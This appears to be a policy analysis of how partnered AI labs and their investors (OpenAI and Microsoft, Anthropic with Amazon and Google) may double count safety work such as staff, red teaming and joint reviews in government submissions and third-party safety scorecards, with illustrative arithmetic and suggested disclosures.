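The first illustration is about staff. A lab reports that 100 people work on safety, and its investor reports 60. Twenty of these people work on a joint project, and both companies include them. The pair has

100 + 60 − 20 = 140 people,

not 160. Neither company has lied, since all 20 people do work on its safety project. But anyone who adds the two totals gets a figure 14 percent too high. If the companies don't disclose the overlap, an outsider can work out only that the true number is somewhere between 100 (if the lab's total already includes everyone the investor counts) and 160.

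The second illustration is about reviews. Two reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious faults. How many faults get past both of them depends on how often they miss the same ones. If p is the share that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

The first term is the share of faults both would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second adds the faults both miss because they have the same blind spots. If p is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent of faults.

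| What the second reviewer does | Correlation | Faults that both miss | New faults the second reviewer finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests independently | 0 | 4% | 16 |
| Tests, but shares some blind spots | 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| Accepts the first reviewer's findings | 1 | 20% | 0 |

In all three cases, a customer might see "two companies reviewed this model", but the second review removes most of the remaining faults in one case and none in another.

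Reviewers may miss the same problems if they try the same published jailbreaks, hire the same outside firm or start from the same list of dangers. A second team that reads the first team's report before starting may also focus on the areas the first team already checked.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI both reported

The two companies' 2023 submissions to the UK government are a good place to check for double counting, because Microsoft wrote that they "should be read together". Microsoft at least warned readers that the two accounts were connected.

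Microsoft and OpenAI both cite the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4 as a joint review, so neither is claiming it as a separate effort. A regulator could still count it twice, once for each company.

The companies' accounts of red teaming are harder to match. OpenAI describes outside experts' tests of GPT-4, and Microsoft describes red teaming with OpenAI for Bing Chat. Neither company gives the dates, the testers' names or a list of findings for the collaboration, so readers can't tell whether these were the same tests or Microsoft's staff ran their own.

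The companies may also have used the same tests as evidence in the files they prepared for the joint board. If so, one set of tests could support OpenAI's account of its outside testing, Microsoft's account of its collaboration, and both companies' accounts of the joint review. This is the closest the two submissions come to double counting, but Microsoft credits OpenAI with part of the work and so does not claim to have tested the model alone.

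Another shared effort is easier to trace because OpenAI and Microsoft both name the industry body involved, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI says it started a working group in the forum to let labs warn each other confidentially about dangerous capabilities. Microsoft says it is helping to develop such a process through the forum. OpenAI's version gives OpenAI more of the credit, but both companies probably mean the same project.

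Microsoft also mentions some work twice in its own submission. In September 2023, Microsoft released a joint study with OpenAI on the failures of text-to-image models. It cites the study once as an example of transparency and again as safety research. The study can fairly count as both, but someone awarding points in each category would credit it twice. OpenAI describes its own tests of DALL-E 3, its image model, but doesn't mention the joint study.

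The clearest case of one company relying on the other is in the voluntary commitments that Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised to refer customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure to the red-teaming results "that OpenAI makes available".

Suppose a hospital built its own software on GPT-4 through Azure. It could read about OpenAI's tests, but Microsoft had promised outside tests only of models it trained itself. Microsoft was open about this, so it wasn't double counting. Still, a hospital that knew only that both companies had made red-teaming commitments might have expected two tests. A referral to OpenAI's tests was also only as useful as the results OpenAI chose to publish.

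OpenAI takes little credit for Microsoft's work in its later reporting. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from early 2025, names METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes among the outsiders that helped assess OpenAI's models. It mentions Microsoft as a co-founder of the Frontier Model Forum and as a partner in a "societal resilience" fund, which promotes ways of showing where digital content came from. It does not present Microsoft's product tests as tests of OpenAI's models.

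### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Anthropic also answered the UK government separately, and their work overlaps less. Amazon describes tests of its own Titan models and does not claim Anthropic's tests of Claude as its own. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covers Anthropic's work in the same nine areas.

Counts of misuse could overlap in future. Amazon said in 2023 that it might give model makers combined, anonymous figures from the classifiers on Bedrock. If Anthropic included those figures in a total for attempted misuse of Claude, and Amazon published a total for Bedrock, the same attempts would be counted in both. An outsider couldn't remove the duplicates, because the shared figures wouldn't identify individual cases.

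Anthropic names neither Amazon nor Google among the outside evaluators on its Transparency Hub, though the list gives examples and may not be complete. Anthropic updated the page on July 23, 2026, about six weeks after Amazon's researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their work led to a fix, so Anthropic could reasonably have counted it as an outside test. Amazon says it doesn't discuss the details of such work. An investor's test can therefore be missing from both companies' lists rather than counted twice.

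METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's. It tested different models for each company, so this isn't double counting either. But if METR's methods miss a certain kind of fault, a cloud company that sells both labs' models may be selling models with the same fault from both labs without knowing it.

### How outside scorers treat the partners

A customer is unlikely to compare all these documents and may look for a score instead. If scorers credited an investor with its partner's work, they would count the same work twice, even if both companies had reported it honestly.

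Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3 percent, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3 and Amazon 66.7.

The researchers mostly assessed partners' work separately. They judged each company by its own flagship model, so Microsoft's public reporting was about Phi-4 and Amazon's was mainly about Nova. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored three out of three for red teaming, while Microsoft and Amazon each scored one. Microsoft missed the point for outside testing, despite OpenAI's outside tests, because it had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models.

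Microsoft also got no point for sharing information with the government. The researchers checked whether Microsoft shared information about its own models, and excluded the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. OpenAI got the point because it gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models.

This choice had a large effect on the scores. The researchers' answers for each company can be used to calculate what each investor would have scored if it had also received every point its partner earned.

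| Investor | Partner lab | Actual score | Score with the partner's points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Google | Anthropic | 76.7% | 96.7% |

All three investors would have scored higher than OpenAI, the actual leader, without doing any more safety work.

Microsoft got one point that depended partly on an OpenAI model, for having a tool to check whether its systems had made a particular image or recording. It qualified because people could inspect the origin labels on images that OpenAI's DALL-E produced through Azure. OpenAI got the same point for a tool that estimates whether DALL-E 3 made an image. The companies used different tools, so the same work was not counted twice.

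Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic each got two points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information about risks. Those two points add 6.7 percentage points to each company's score. This is fair to each company, since each did join, but all the points reflect membership in the same forum, not four separate ways for the companies to warn each other.

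By contrast, on the question about sharing information with other companies, Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything that partners exchanged through a commercial relationship. Microsoft and OpenAI could exchange detailed test results before every launch and get no credit on that question, while membership of an industry body earned the point. The rule stops companies from presenting ordinary business contact as safety work, but it could also exclude a good joint review.

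Microsoft gained very little from OpenAI's work. It lost points for what it had not shown about its own models, not for failing to repeat OpenAI's tests. None of the 30 questions covers how carefully an investor checks a model it gets from a partner, which is a large part of the job for Microsoft. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role in the supply chain, which would let scorers assess those checks.

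The scores also depend on what companies choose to publish. A company that did the work but didn't publish it got a zero. The two people who first scored each answer agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A gap of one or two points between partners therefore doesn't mean much.

An earlier review gave the paired companies separate scores. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the companies' 2023 submissions with 42 practices the UK government recommended, giving up to two points for each. Microsoft scored 75 percent and OpenAI 74 percent.

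OpenAI and Microsoft both lost points because OpenAI had not yet published its policy for handling increasingly capable models. The reviewers wrote that Microsoft "simply refers to" that unfinished policy. Marking both down was fair if every company needs its own policy, but if Microsoft only needed a sound policy covering the models it used, the reviewers counted one failure twice.

The review's comments don't mention the joint board, so they don't show whether both companies got credit for it. Amazon clearly did not receive Anthropic's score. Anthropic scored 82 percent, partly because it was the only company that had published a policy of this kind, and Amazon scored 58 percent.

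The latest major index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), avoids counting the same safety work twice by leaving out two of the investors, Microsoft and Amazon. Published in July, it grades nine companies that develop models, including Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 measures, mostly from public documents and a survey.

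According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* page, OpenAI leads on risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. The index doesn't grade Microsoft, so Microsoft can't get credit there for that work. But a business that buys an OpenAI model through Azure can look up only OpenAI's grade, which doesn't show whether Microsoft did its share.

Scorers can avoid crediting a company for its partner's work by testing each company directly. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, an older comparison, scored companies partly by sending them test reports to see whether their systems for receiving them worked. Out of 20 points, Microsoft got 18 and OpenAI 12, while Anthropic got 13, Amazon 6 and Google full marks. Amazon could not raise its score by citing Anthropic's reporting system. This method suits simple tasks like answering reports,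 but outsiders can't easily use it to check a confidential review of an unreleased model.

### What the companies would have to disclose

These documents describe safety testing too vaguely, especially the red teaming of GPT-4, to rule out that an investor and its partner lab passed off one test as two. None of them shows that this happened.

The companies could settle most such questions by giving each important test a reference number and publishing who ran it, when, and on which version of the model. If Microsoft and OpenAI both cited test 17, readers would know that it was a single test. For staff totals, the companies could count people on joint projects separately. In the earlier illustration, the lab and the investor would report 80 people who work only for the lab's program, 40 only for the investor's, and 20 on the joint project.

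Anthropic already lists its safety work on its Transparency Hub and notes which of its international commitments each part helps meet, so readers can see when one activity serves several commitments. Wang and colleagues praised an earlier Anthropic page for making such overlaps clear. Anthropic could also name any partner that reports the same work.

A list of tests would still not show how much a second review had added. The investor would also have to publish how many serious faults its team found that the lab had missed. In the second illustration, this number distinguishes an independent reviewer from one who only accepts the lab's findings.

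A second team that finds no new faults may still have done its own testing, because the lab might have found everything already. The companies could check this by planting known faults in a test version of a model and seeing which ones each team caught. That would also give them a rough estimate of how often both teams miss the same faults.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of a fault could help an attacker, and Wang and colleagues note that a company may not be free to publish information it shares with another company. Microsoft might need OpenAI's permission to reveal that its testers had found serious problems in an OpenAI model, which OpenAI might not want to give. But publishing only the number of faults, after they are fixed, would help an attacker very little, and the partners could agree in their contract that either may publish it.
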